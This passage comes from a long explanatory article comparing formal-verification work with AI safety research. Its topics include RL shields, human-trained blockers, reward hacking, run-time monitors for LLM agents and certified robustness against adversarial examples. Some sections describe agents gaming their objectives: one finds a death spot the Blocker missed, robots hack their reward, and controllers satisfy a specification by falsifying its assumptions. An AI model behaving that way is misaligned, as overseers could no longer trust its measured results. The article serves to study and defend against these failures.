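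Cofer expected two kinds of network to qualify first. If a failure would have only minor consequences, regulators could treat the network as a black box and rely on testing. If a network has only a few numerical inputs with known limits, as ACAS Xu does, developers might be able to verify it even for critical uses. He did not think image-processing networks could yet meet the strictest requirements. According to AVweb, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a landing guidance system as an example to study whether a process from EASA and the company Daedalean could satisfy FAA rules.

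For more complex networks, run-time monitors were more practical. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls them the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term. The program helped develop an existing idea, since the industry standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, first appeared in 2017, before the DARPA teams started work. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes run-time safety limits that engineers put on the VISTA F-16, an experimental fighter jet.

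There is less evidence that the Defense Department adopted the program's tools. DARPA planned to release them through the department's artificial intelligence center. A May 2022 summary from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), describes the program's goals but reports no use of its tools in a military test. DARPA later funded Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. CSIAC's *How can we build robust, assured, and therefore trustworthy artificial intelligence* quotes ANSR's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, as saying that this combination is the key to trustworthy autonomous systems.

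Research on the tools has continued. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extended NNV to video, three-dimensional images and networks whose weights may be slightly wrong. NNV also took part in the 2026 verification competition. It now has a mode that uses conformal prediction for networks too large for its exact and approximate methods, but Ladner and colleagues report that this mode can give only probabilistic guarantees.

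## Were the two agendas working on the same problems?

The two agendas overlapped on two of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed: how a system can learn by trial and error without causing harm, and how it should cope with conditions unlike its training. The other three problems come from an objective that is wrong or too expensive to check. Formal methods were little help with these, because a proof takes the objective as given. Verification researchers also worked on modeling the environment and providing assurance about whole systems, which the learning-centered agenda mostly left out.

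| Problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Nearest problem in verification research | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe exploration | keeping a learning system within a set of safe states | close |
| Robustness to distributional shift | monitoring the assumptions behind a proof | close |
| Avoiding reward hacking | systems that meet a specification by making its assumptions false | partial |
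| Scalable oversight | inferring a specification from examples of behavior | weak |
| Avoiding negative side effects | none | none |
| none | modeling the environment | none |
| none | assurance about a whole system | none |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) divides safety problems in a similar way. In its small game worlds, an agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a failure a robustness problem if the two are the same, and a specification problem if they differ, meaning that the reward itself is wrong. The two problems that verification researchers took up, safe exploration and distributional shift, are both robustness problems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same worlds with language-model agents.

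DARPA's second technical area covered both shared problems. Neema's example was a ship that learns to pursue an evading vessel while its engineers build an assurance case that the ship still obeys the rules for preventing collisions at sea.

### How a shield works

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it does not know. Many programs sometimes choose actions at random, which is harmless in a video game but can crash a helicopter. Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers often hard-code a response to danger, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it is too close to the ground. This works if there are only a few dangers and the designers know them all.

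The designers also have to work out how close is too close. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, found a way to compute this. A shield is a small program that sits between the learning agent and its environment and blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation of a written rule. Their running example is a tank that holds 100 liters of hot water. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy. The shield takes four steps to build and use:

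1. **Write the rule in temporal logic.** The tank must never run dry or overflow, so G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. With X for "at the next step," one half of that is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).
2. **Write an abstract model of the environment.** Between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in if the valve is open, and nothing if it is closed. The model leaves out how the heater uses energy, which the agent has to discover.
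3. **Compute the safe actions.** A program treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the worst flows that the model allows. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. Then it marks every state in which the environment could leave the agent with no way to avoid a lost state, and repeats this until nothing changes. An action is safe if it leads to an unmarked state.
4. **Filter the agent's choices.** The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets it choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

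For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the result is easy to check by hand. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 liters. The level could then reach 99 liters from 93, which is allowed, but 100 from 94, which is not, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 liters over three seconds, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

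Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield enforces its rule and blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then break the rule. But the proof depends on the model. If 3 liters a second flowed in, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 102. The shield is built so that any such departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after one.

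### What the experiments showed

The researchers tested shields in four simulated settings:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit colored areas in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one of the two worlds without staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only the agents without a shield ever broke the rules.
- **Driving.** A car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still hitting walls at the end of training. With one it never did, and it learned faster.
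- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation and left the agent's score unchanged.
- **The water tank.** Agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but those with a shield got there much sooner.

Computing each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less, but these were easy cases. In the grid worlds, the model of the environment was exact. In Seaquest, the agent learned from the screen image, but the shield got the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, so it didn't have to recognize anything in an image.

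A shield also has to stay on after training, because an agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

### Using a person as the shield

One month earlier, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had tested a filter from the learning-centered side. (Girish Sastry, then at Oxford, is not the Shankar Sastry who co-wrote the Verified AI paper.) The two groups had built much the same device independently. Saunders and colleagues cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but no work on shields, and Alshiekh and colleagues did not cite "Concrete Problems."

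In their version, a person watches the agent play an Atari game for about four hours and blocks any action that looks catastrophic, without anyone writing a rule. A neural network, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions and then takes over permanently. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the Pong Blocker also worked on an agent that had been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

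Road Runner was harder. The agent must not die on the first level, but dying at the right moment lets it replay part of that level and score more points than it would on the next one. An early Blocker worked until the agent had seen 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position the Blocker did not recognize as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame. The rate without any oversight was 0.005.

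Training had been, in effect, a search for the Blocker's mistakes. Training with a shield would be the same kind of search, but a shield computed from a correct model makes no mistakes.

Human time was the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the time per observation by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Catastrophes are much rarer when the agent already avoids most of them. At one per 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

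They also tried punishing the agent for catastrophes without blocking them, but the agent never stopped causing them. In Pong, it kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Penalties also worked poorly alongside formal filters. In the larger of Alshiekh's grid worlds, agents penalized for blocked actions settled on worse routes. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues found in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) that such penalties lowered performance and did not steer the agent away from unsafe states. This is fairly good evidence for keeping the filter in place, whoever builds it.

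### What each method has to know in advance

Amodei and colleagues reviewed several other remedies for unsafe exploration. One is to change what the agent maximizes. Suppose one way of mopping always earns 10 points, and another earns 12 points 99 times out of 100 but otherwise causes a short circuit and loses 100 points. An ordinary agent prefers the second because its average is higher, at 10.88 points. An agent that maximizes its worst result prefers the first, but only if it knows about the short circuit, and an agent without a model of the world usually has to cause one to learn that it can happen.

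| Method | What people have to supply | How harm can still occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shield | a rule, a model of what leads to danger, and measurements of the quantities in the rule | the model or the measurements are wrong |
| Human oversight | someone who recognizes danger in time, and enough examples to train a replacement | the replacement meets something unfamiliar |
| Risk-sensitive objective | a reward that already counts the harm | the agent has to experience the harm first |
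| Demonstrations | recordings of an expert doing the task | the agent departs from what the expert did |
| Simulation | a simulator that is accurate about dangers | reality differs from the simulator |

Another remedy on their list closely resembles a shield. If engineers have a model of the environment and a policy they trust, the agent can try anything from which the trusted policy could still recover. For example, a drone may dive as long as the trusted policy could pull it out in time. Seshia and colleagues mentioned similar work, in which engineers compute a "safety envelope" in advance and a learning program adjusts the controller within that envelope.

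The shield's requirements are the hardest to meet outside a simulator. Fulton and colleagues, who work on verification themselves, named three things that such methods assume: a description of the world in terms of positions and speeds, a model of what every other agent might do, and physics accurate enough to predict the effects. They used the car that must stop at a sign. It may always brake, and it may accelerate only if

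2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv),

where x is its position, m the position of the sign, v its speed, b its braking, A its acceleration and ε the time between decisions. At 20 meters per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.05, the sign has to be at least 41.4 meters away. The inequality is simple to check, but no sensor reports m. The car has to find the sign in a camera image first.

Fulton and colleagues tried to close this gap in Road Runner, the game where the early Blocker had failed. Their program finds the Coyote and other dangerous objects by comparing the screen with small reference pictures, then applies a logical rule to their positions. The agent still learns from the whole image, so it can go after birdseed, which the rule does not cover. The researchers acknowledged that they could not guarantee the picture matching was correct. Both methods therefore depend on recognition,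 but this program only has to locate objects, while the Blocker also had to judge what was dangerous.

### Distributional shift and contracts

In the other shared problem, a model trains on data from one distribution, p₀, and then has to work on another, p*. Amodei and colleagues wanted the model to perform well on p* as often as possible and to detect when it did not. They had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy ones.

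One standard remedy gives each training example the weight p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose 10 percent of the training recordings are noisy, but half of the recordings in use will be. Each noisy recording then gets a weight of 5, and each clean one 0.56. If the system gets 5 percent of words wrong in clean recordings and 30 percent in noisy ones, its error rate on the training mix is 7.5 percent without the weights and 17.5 percent with them, which matches its error rate in use. The method fails if the training data contain no noisy recordings. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which nobody can test without labeled data from p*, so the method can fail without warning.

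"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" borrowed the idea of contracts from software design, and Collins Aerospace later applied the same idea to its taxiing system. According to the paper, most learned systems have an "extremely brittle implicit contract," meaning that they work if new data have the same distribution as the training data. This condition is rarely met and hard to check. The paper called for "machine learning with contracts," or systems that perform well under weaker conditions that people can reason about. It pointed to two methods from verification research. In reachability analysis, a system improves its performance on the condition that a cautious policy can always return it to a safe region. In model repair, engineers change a trained model so that it satisfies a safety property.

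The two papers are most similar here. A contract has the same form as the verification theorem that Russell and colleagues described, and the monitored assumptions of Seshia and colleagues are contracts that a car checks while driving. Amodei and colleagues cited two papers for reachability analysis, one of which has Shankar Sastry as an author. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems," had published on verifying physical systems. Seshia and colleagues cited "Concrete Problems" and described their own ideas as a complement to it.

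A Verified AI monitor checks a stated condition, such as whether the brakes still deliver B, while monitors in the learning-centered agenda were mostly meant to detect that inputs or errors had changed, without knowing beforehand which change would matter. DARPA's teams used both kinds. The conformal prediction in Vanderbilt's monitors comes from statistical learning, and "Concrete Problems" had already listed a tutorial on it as relevant work.

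### A proof about the wrong objective

The 2015 research priorities describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which illustrates why the other three problems are different. Suppose a room contains one liter of dirt, and an engineer turns the instruction into a requirement to collect at least five liters. The verifier returns NO for a robot that cleans the room and stops, because it has collected only one liter. If the robot instead empties its container onto the floor four times and cleans it up again each time, it has collected five liters, and the verifier returns YES. Both answers are correct, so a better verifier would return the same ones.

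Requiring a clean floor instead fixes the example, but someone has to notice the problem first. Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes. Often a designer can only reward what a sensor detects, so a robot that earns points for seeing no mess can close its eyes. In other cases, the designer rewards something that usually accompanies success, such as the amount of bleach used, and the robot pours bleach down the drain to raise its score.

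"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recommended formal verification for one cause of reward hacking, programming errors. If a bug lets an agent overwrite its own score, a proof about the scoring program could rule out that bug. The proof would not help when a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain, because the scoring program works exactly as its designer wrote it.

Formal methods researchers knew of a related problem. Programs that build a controller automatically from a specification look for any system that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold," so a controller can satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compared this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

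One of their examples is a system that must grant every request at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming, and that nobody repeats a request before the system has granted it. The system can satisfy the specification by granting nothing, because nobody can then make another request and the assumption that requests keep coming fails. A stricter reading of the specification rules this out, but not if the system only has to grant requests "eventually." Bloem and colleagues reviewed the known remedies and found that each had some shortcoming.

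This is a partial counterpart to reward hacking. The guarantee in their example was what people wanted, and the loophole came from how it was logically combined with the assumptions, whereas in the vacuum cleaner example the guarantee itself is wrong.

### Side effects and oversight

A robot that gets a reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase that stands in its way. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, and a verification researcher can add "the vase stays upright" to Φ. Neither can list everything in a building that a robot might damage. What Amodei and colleagues wanted was a general way to express "do the task without side effects," and they went through several candidates:

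- Penalize any difference from the starting state. The robot would then also try to stop other people from changing things.
- Penalize only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box.
- Penalize the robot's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it could bring about. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because it is either pressed or not. The robot might also break the vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

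None of them worked as stated. The verification agenda included no such search, because it protects only what is listed in its requirements. This matters less for a car, since requiring a minimum distance from every object protects most of what the car could damage.

Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent on an objective that people can judge but don't have time to judge often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the example of how happy a user would be with the cleaning robot's work after inspecting it for a few hours. The paper proposed training agents that see their reward only some of the time and learn quicker substitutes for it. The robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt does too. As a first experiment, the paper suggested giving the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes.

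In verification this difficulty hardly arises, because a computer can evaluate Φ on every run. The nearest idea is specification mining, the inference from examples that Seshia and colleagues proposed for testing learned components. But it extracts regularities from what a system does, and a regularity can be a bad habit. They also conceded that writing a specification is perhaps impossible if the task "involves a version of the Turing test." (Whether anyone could specify human wishes at all became one of the disputes between the two groups.)

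### What the verification side had

"Concrete Problems" uses a fictional cleaning robot as its example and does not model the office where the robot works. The paper suggests remedies and experiments for each of its five problems, but it has no method for combining them into a claim that the robot is safe to switch on. Solving one problem, such as safe exploration, would not rule out other faults, such as failing brakes.

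The verification researchers had to write down E, the model of the environment, before they could prove anything. This made their results narrow but their assumptions visible. For example, when the cruise control became unsafe once its model included friction, the cause could be traced because the original proof specified exactly which physics it relied on. A high average reward in training doesn't identify the assumptions it depends on. Assurance cases helped make assumptions visible for whole systems by connecting the evidence about a network to the brakes, the monitors and the backup controller.

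### Shields for language-model agents

Shielding has a new use in software agents, which are language models that can send messages, change files or make payments. The main argument for this use, given in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), is that training makes harmful actions less likely but cannot guarantee that an agent will never break a particular rule. A separate program that checks each action can guarantee this for rules it can express.

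*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduced Agent-C, which works much like a shield that offers only safe actions. A developer writes rules about the order of events, such as requiring an agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Agent-C translates these rules into logic and prevents the model from generating actions that break them. On several benchmarks, agents always followed the rules, caused no harm, and completed at least as many tasks as with other safeguards. *ProbGuard* (2025), which cites the 2017 shielding work, instead tries to predict violations. *MENTOR* (2026) applies shielding to the procedures that agents follow when they use tools, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) combines temporal rules with contracts.

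These filters have an advantage over the ones for cars and robots because a payment request arrives as text with named fields, whereas a car's filter depends on recognizing things like stop signs in images. The rules still have to be right, and language models now write some of those too. The Agent-C paper showed that a model can turn a company's written policy into formal rules, but if the model mistranslates the policy, Agent-C will enforce the mistake every time.

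## What did verification and machine learning researchers build together?

Verification and machine learning researchers worked together most closely on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A verification researcher can give a prover the specification "no small change to the input changes the label", and a machine learning researcher can turn it into a training objective. Between 2017 and 2019, this led to networks trained specifically so that the specification could be proved, and researchers from both fields together measured how much a popular defense helps. They also proved that a machine learning program had no coding errors.

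### A specification both sides could write

Take an image x with the correct label y, and measure the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has to give the label y to every image x + δ for which

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

If ε is 0.1, an attacker may lighten or darken each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. The network computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so the specification holds if y's score stays above every other label's score for every image the attacker can produce. Researchers call the difference between y's score and another label's score the margin.

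No useful network can satisfy the specification around every possible image. Gopinath and colleagues pointed out that it fails at legitimate boundaries between labels. A long enough chain of small changes turns any 3 into an 8, so a network whose answer never changed within ε would have to give both the same label. Researchers instead check the specification around each image in a test set. The certified error is the share of test images for which they have no proof, including those the network gets wrong even when unaltered. No attack within ε can raise the error rate on that test set above the certified error.

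Machine learning researchers wanted such a limit because their defenses kept failing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defenses that later work found to be weaker than first reported. Surviving an attack is weak evidence that a network is robust, because the attack can miss changes that would fool it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten 8 that withstood a standard 200-step attack from 10 random starting points. An exhaustive search of the same range of changes then found a version that the network read as a 2.

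### How certified training works

Exact verifiers such as Reluplex could settle the question for one image at a time, but they could take hours even on networks with a few hundred hidden units. Training changes the weights many thousands of times, and each change would require a new search. Certified training uses a faster calculation that may overestimate the danger but never underestimates it:

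1. **Bound the worst case.** Calculate a value that the margin can't fall below anywhere within ε of the image.
2. **Make the bound differentiable.** Write it as a formula in the network's weights, so that the training program can work out how a small change in each weight would move it.
3. **Train against the bound.** Calculate the training error as if the worst case were the network's actual output, and adjust the weights to reduce that error.

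Suppose a classifier with two pixels, two labels and no hidden layer has a margin of 3x₁ − 2x₂ plus an offset, and the margin equals 0.4 at some image. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1 lowers the first and raises the second by that amount, which reduces the margin by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. The margin is now −0.1 and the label is wrong. If training shrinks the first weight to 1.5 and changes the offset to keep the original margin at 0.4, the largest possible reduction is 0.35, so every image within the attacker's range gets the right label.

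This bound is exact because the margin has the same slope everywhere. In a network with ReLUs, the slope changes whenever a unit switches on or off, so the bound has to cover all the slopes that occur within the range.

Adversarial training, the main alternative, uses an attack to find bad images within ε and trains the network on them. The attack may miss the worst image, so training can reduce the measured error by moving to weights for which the attack works badly. A loose certified bound instead overstates the error, so training tends to avoid weights for which the bound is loose.

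### The first certificates

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," also worked on one of the first two methods of this kind. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) looked for the steepest slope anywhere within ε of the image, for networks with one hidden layer. Several earlier defenses had flattened the slope at the training images but left it steep a short distance away, which stronger attacks exploited.

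To bound the slope, they let each hidden unit be anywhere between fully off and fully on, even in combinations that no image could produce. Finding the steepest slope exactly is still too hard, since the problem resembles a well-known NP-hard one. They replaced it with a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently, whose answer is never smaller than the true steepest slope. The program depends only on the weights, so one solution for each pair of labels covers every image.

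"Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" reports a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network with 500 hidden units and attacks that could change each pixel by at most ε = 0.1. The network's error was 4.2 percent on unaltered images and 16 percent under a strong attack. The certified error, an upper limit proven for every attack of that size, was 35 percent, so the true worst case lies between 16 and 35 percent.

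Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, extended certified training to deeper networks. They enclosed each ReLU in the triangle Ehlers had used, which turns the search for the worst case into a linear program. Solving one for every image and every wrong label would still take too long. Each linear program has a "dual," a second problem for which any valid solution, even a poor one, gives a guaranteed bound on the first. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has nearly the same structure as the backward pass that training programs use to calculate slopes. One modified backward pass therefore gives a bound, but it requires the range of each unit's input, and computing those ranges layer by layer takes most of the time.

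On MNIST with ε = 0.1, their network had an ordinary error of 1.80 percent and a certified error of 5.82 percent. The strongest attack they tried raised the error to 4.11 percent, so the certified bound was fairly tight. A normally trained network had an ordinary error of 1.07 percent, but the same attack raised it to 81.68 percent. Training took about five hours and used between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing as usual.

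Their certificate can also serve as a monitor after deployment, when nobody knows the right label. If the bound shows that every image within ε of an input gets the same label, the input can't be an attack made by altering a correctly classified image by at most ε. If the bound doesn't show this, the monitor raises an alarm. It catches every such attack, but some of its alarms are false.

Much of the improvement in certified error from 35 percent to 5.82 percent came from the deeper network. On identical small networks, Wong and Kolter's training gave a certified error of 26 percent, and the semidefinite method gave 35 percent. Each certificate guaranteed very little on the network trained for the other, with certified errors of 93 and 99 percent. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later introduced a tighter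 certificate that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks not trained for it. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proved that this certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually loose for several layers.

### Why the loosest bounds gave the best results

Gowal's team at DeepMind used interval bounds, which are often far too wide to be useful for an ordinary network. But computing them takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, which makes it practical to train larger networks.

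If a layer's inputs have midpoints μ and can vary by r on either side, its weighted sums have midpoints Wμ + b and can vary by |W|r, where W contains the weights, b the biases, and |W| the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. At the last layer, the program uses the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest possible score for every other label.

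Training directly on this worst case didn't work well. Gowal and colleagues started with ordinary training and ε = 0, then slowly raised ε and the weight on the worst case until the worst case counted as much as the ordinary error. The networks adapted to the bounds. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone gave a certified error of 8.21 percent. An exact solver, with a limit of ten minutes per image, only reduced this to 8.05 percent.

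| Method | Images | ε | Certified error | Ordinary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | 0.1 | 35% | 4.2% |
| Wong and Kolter | MNIST | 0.1 | 5.82% | 1.80% |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST | 0.1 | 2.23% | 1.06% |
| Wong and Kolter | Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 0.1 | 34.53% | 21.73% |
| Wong and Kolter | SVHN, house numbers | 0.01 | 40.67% | 20.38% |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small color photographs | 8/255 | 67.96% | 50.51% |
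| Gowal and colleagues | ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 93.87% | 84.04% |

Handwritten digits are an easy case. On CIFAR-10, the network had a certificate for about a third of the test images, but it misclassified half of the full test set even without an attack, compared with 16.66 percent for a normally trained network. The ImageNet result was the first of its kind, but its error rate was only modestly lower than the 99.9 percent of a network that always gives the same answer.

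Verification researchers also recommended that engineers design networks to be easier to verify. At SysML, a machine learning systems conference, Kuper and colleagues suggested in 2018 that engineers remove unnecessary weights and use low-precision arithmetic, which they already did to save memory and power. Raghunathan and colleagues compared certified training to writing software so that it can be verified.

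### How much does adversarial training help?

Nicholas Carlini, who had broken several defenses, worked with three of the researchers behind Reluplex to measure one that nobody had broken. Their method, described in Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, starts with a successful attack on an image. Suppose the attack changes each pixel by at most 0.08. Reluplex then determines whether any change of up to 0.04 would also work. If so, Reluplex next checks 0.02, and if not, 0.06. The search stops once it has found the smallest successful change to within 0.001.

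The researchers trained two small MNIST networks with three layers of 24 units each, one normally and one with adversarial training. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases per network. Reluplex finished 38 cases on the normally trained network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, with 35 cases finished on both. In those 35, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

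This shows that the defense did more than defeat known attacks, because no future attack can succeed with a smaller change in those 35 cases. However, the defense made the network easier to attack in seven of them, where the smallest successful change shrank by an average of 12.8 percent. The 35 cases are not a random sample, because they include only those where Reluplex finished on both networks.

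The study also tested Carlini's own attack. In the cases where Reluplex finished, the attack changed inputs by an average of about 12 percent more than necessary, though in some cases a change 30 or 40 percent smaller would have worked. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* calls this the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness, but notes that the method is too slow for large networks. The method was useful for checking a defense that needed less computation and that engineers could use on networks of any size.

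### A training program with a proof

The other joint project dealt with bugs in the software that trains a network. Such bugs are hard to notice because noisy data or a poor choice of model can cause the same symptoms. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes a fault in Theano, a widely used program, that made one model's error grow without limit during training. Theano's developers had not found the cause. Percy Liang also worked on the semidefinite certificates, and David Dill on Reluplex.

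Verification and machine learning researchers wrote a training program called Certigrad in Lean, a language in which people can write programs, state theorems and have a computer check the proofs. One of their examples is the function log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). If a programmer mistakenly wrote 1/(1 + eˣ) for the slope, a test at x = 0 would still pass because both formulas give 0.5 there, but at x = 2 they give 0.88 and 0.12. A programmer who tried to prove the mistaken formula correct in Lean couldn't finish, because the remaining step would be to show that the two formulas are equal. That step exposes the error and shows the programmer the right formula.

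Certigrad handles models that include random steps, so the slopes it calculates vary from run to run. The main theorem states that their average equals the true slope of the expected error:

E[calculated slope] = slope of E[error].

The researchers began with a program that always returned zero and used the failed proof steps as a guide to writing the real one. They then wrote a faster version, and the proof revealed two mistakes in it. The proof also revealed conditions missing from their specification, such as the requirement that certain integrals exist.

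Such a proof can still rest on a false assumption. If a developer assumes in Lean that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0, Lean can prove that 0 = 1, and then any other statement. Selsam and his co-authors left some conditions out of their early assumptions to save work, and corrected those assumptions before relying on the final proof.

Certigrad took 7 percent longer than Google's TensorFlow for each pass through the training data, in a test with one MNIST model on two processor cores. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the running program rounds them and uses an unverified matrix library, Eigen. Within those limits, the proof rules out the kind of programming error for which Amodei and colleagues had recommended formal verification, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the trained model will do.

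*AutoAssumption* (2026) uses Lean to prove properties of algorithms for running machine learning systems, with a language model choosing the assumptions. A proof can show, for example, that one algorithm for clearing memory uses less memory than another. Researchers still have to measure the quality of a language model's answers with benchmarks, because that quality depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands. A person also has to check that the formal statement means what engineers in the field intend.

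### DeepMind's verification group

By 2019 DeepMind had a seven-member Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, including Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Sven Gowal. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, March 2019) defined a bug the way a formal methods researcher would, as any behavior inconsistent with a system's specification. Its list of possible specifications included safety limits and agreement with the laws of physics, as well as robustness to small changes.

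They described three lines of work: certified training, sound but incomplete verification with bounds tighter than plain intervals, and adversarial testing. Adversarial testing resembles the falsification the Berkeley group used on cars, although their article does not mention that group. The testing program sometimes learns from experience which situations to try, and it could find failures in minutes that would have taken random testing days. Some agents that on average navigated mazes as well as people turned out to fail completely on very simple mazes.

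The article also calls for systems that can start with partial specifications from people and "learn further specifications from evaluative feedback," meaning people's judgments of what the system does. Unlike the specification mining that Seshia and colleagues had proposed, this would let people reject unwanted behavior before it became part of the specification. The approach is similar to scalable oversight and is also limited by the time people have to give feedback. A proof that a system met a learned specification would not reveal mistakes in the specification itself.

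### Are small pixel changes the right specification?

Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, argued that the specification had little to do with real security. They found no convincing case of a product or service that someone would want to attack and could attack only with changes too small for a person to see. A common example in the literature was a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and a car already has to cope with missing signs. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade detection, because the viewers don't mind.

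They also considered pixel-by-pixel distance a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but can change many pixel values by a large amount. To show what this measure leaves out, they attacked the best MNIST defense of the time, an adversarially trained network, by changing only the background around each digit. Anyone could still read the digits, but the network got all of them wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, typically within six attempts.

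Their argument about ordinary errors applies to certified training. An attacker who may submit any image can try unaltered ones until the network makes a mistake. With the CIFAR-10 networks above, that would take about six attempts against the normal network and two against the certified one.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with this part in a section of his own. He argued that the number of errors a network makes matters less to an attacker than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. He thought the choice of model should depend on how often attackers are present, and cited a hardened model that was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

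The same calculation gives different answers for Gowal's networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the normal network's error was 0.65 percent without an attack and at least 27.72 percent with one, while the certified network's was 1.06 percent without an attack and at most 2.23 percent with one. The certified network makes fewer errors overall once about 1.6 percent of the images come from an attacker. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where the normal network misclassified every attacked image, the threshold is about 51 percent. Certification was therefore worthwhile for digits but hard to justify for photographs, even if attackers stayed within the ε limit.

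Researchers working on certificates mostly accepted that the specification was too narrow. Wong and Kolter noted that patterned glasses can fool face recognition and simple rotations can fool image classifiers, and their method covered neither. Kohli and colleagues defended the study of small changes as an "excellent testbed" for methods that could later serve more relevant specifications. Goodfellow and two colleagues had originally proposed it as a toy problem on which progress would be easy to measure. But by 2018 the best solutions worked by optimizing that one measure, and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

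The testbed argument is stronger for verification than for security. Bounds can cover any range of inputs that someone can describe, such as the speeds and angles in ACAS Xu, but someone still has to describe the changes that matter. TaxiNet failed because of shadows and dim morning light, and a certificate for tiny independent changes to each pixel would have covered neither.

### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

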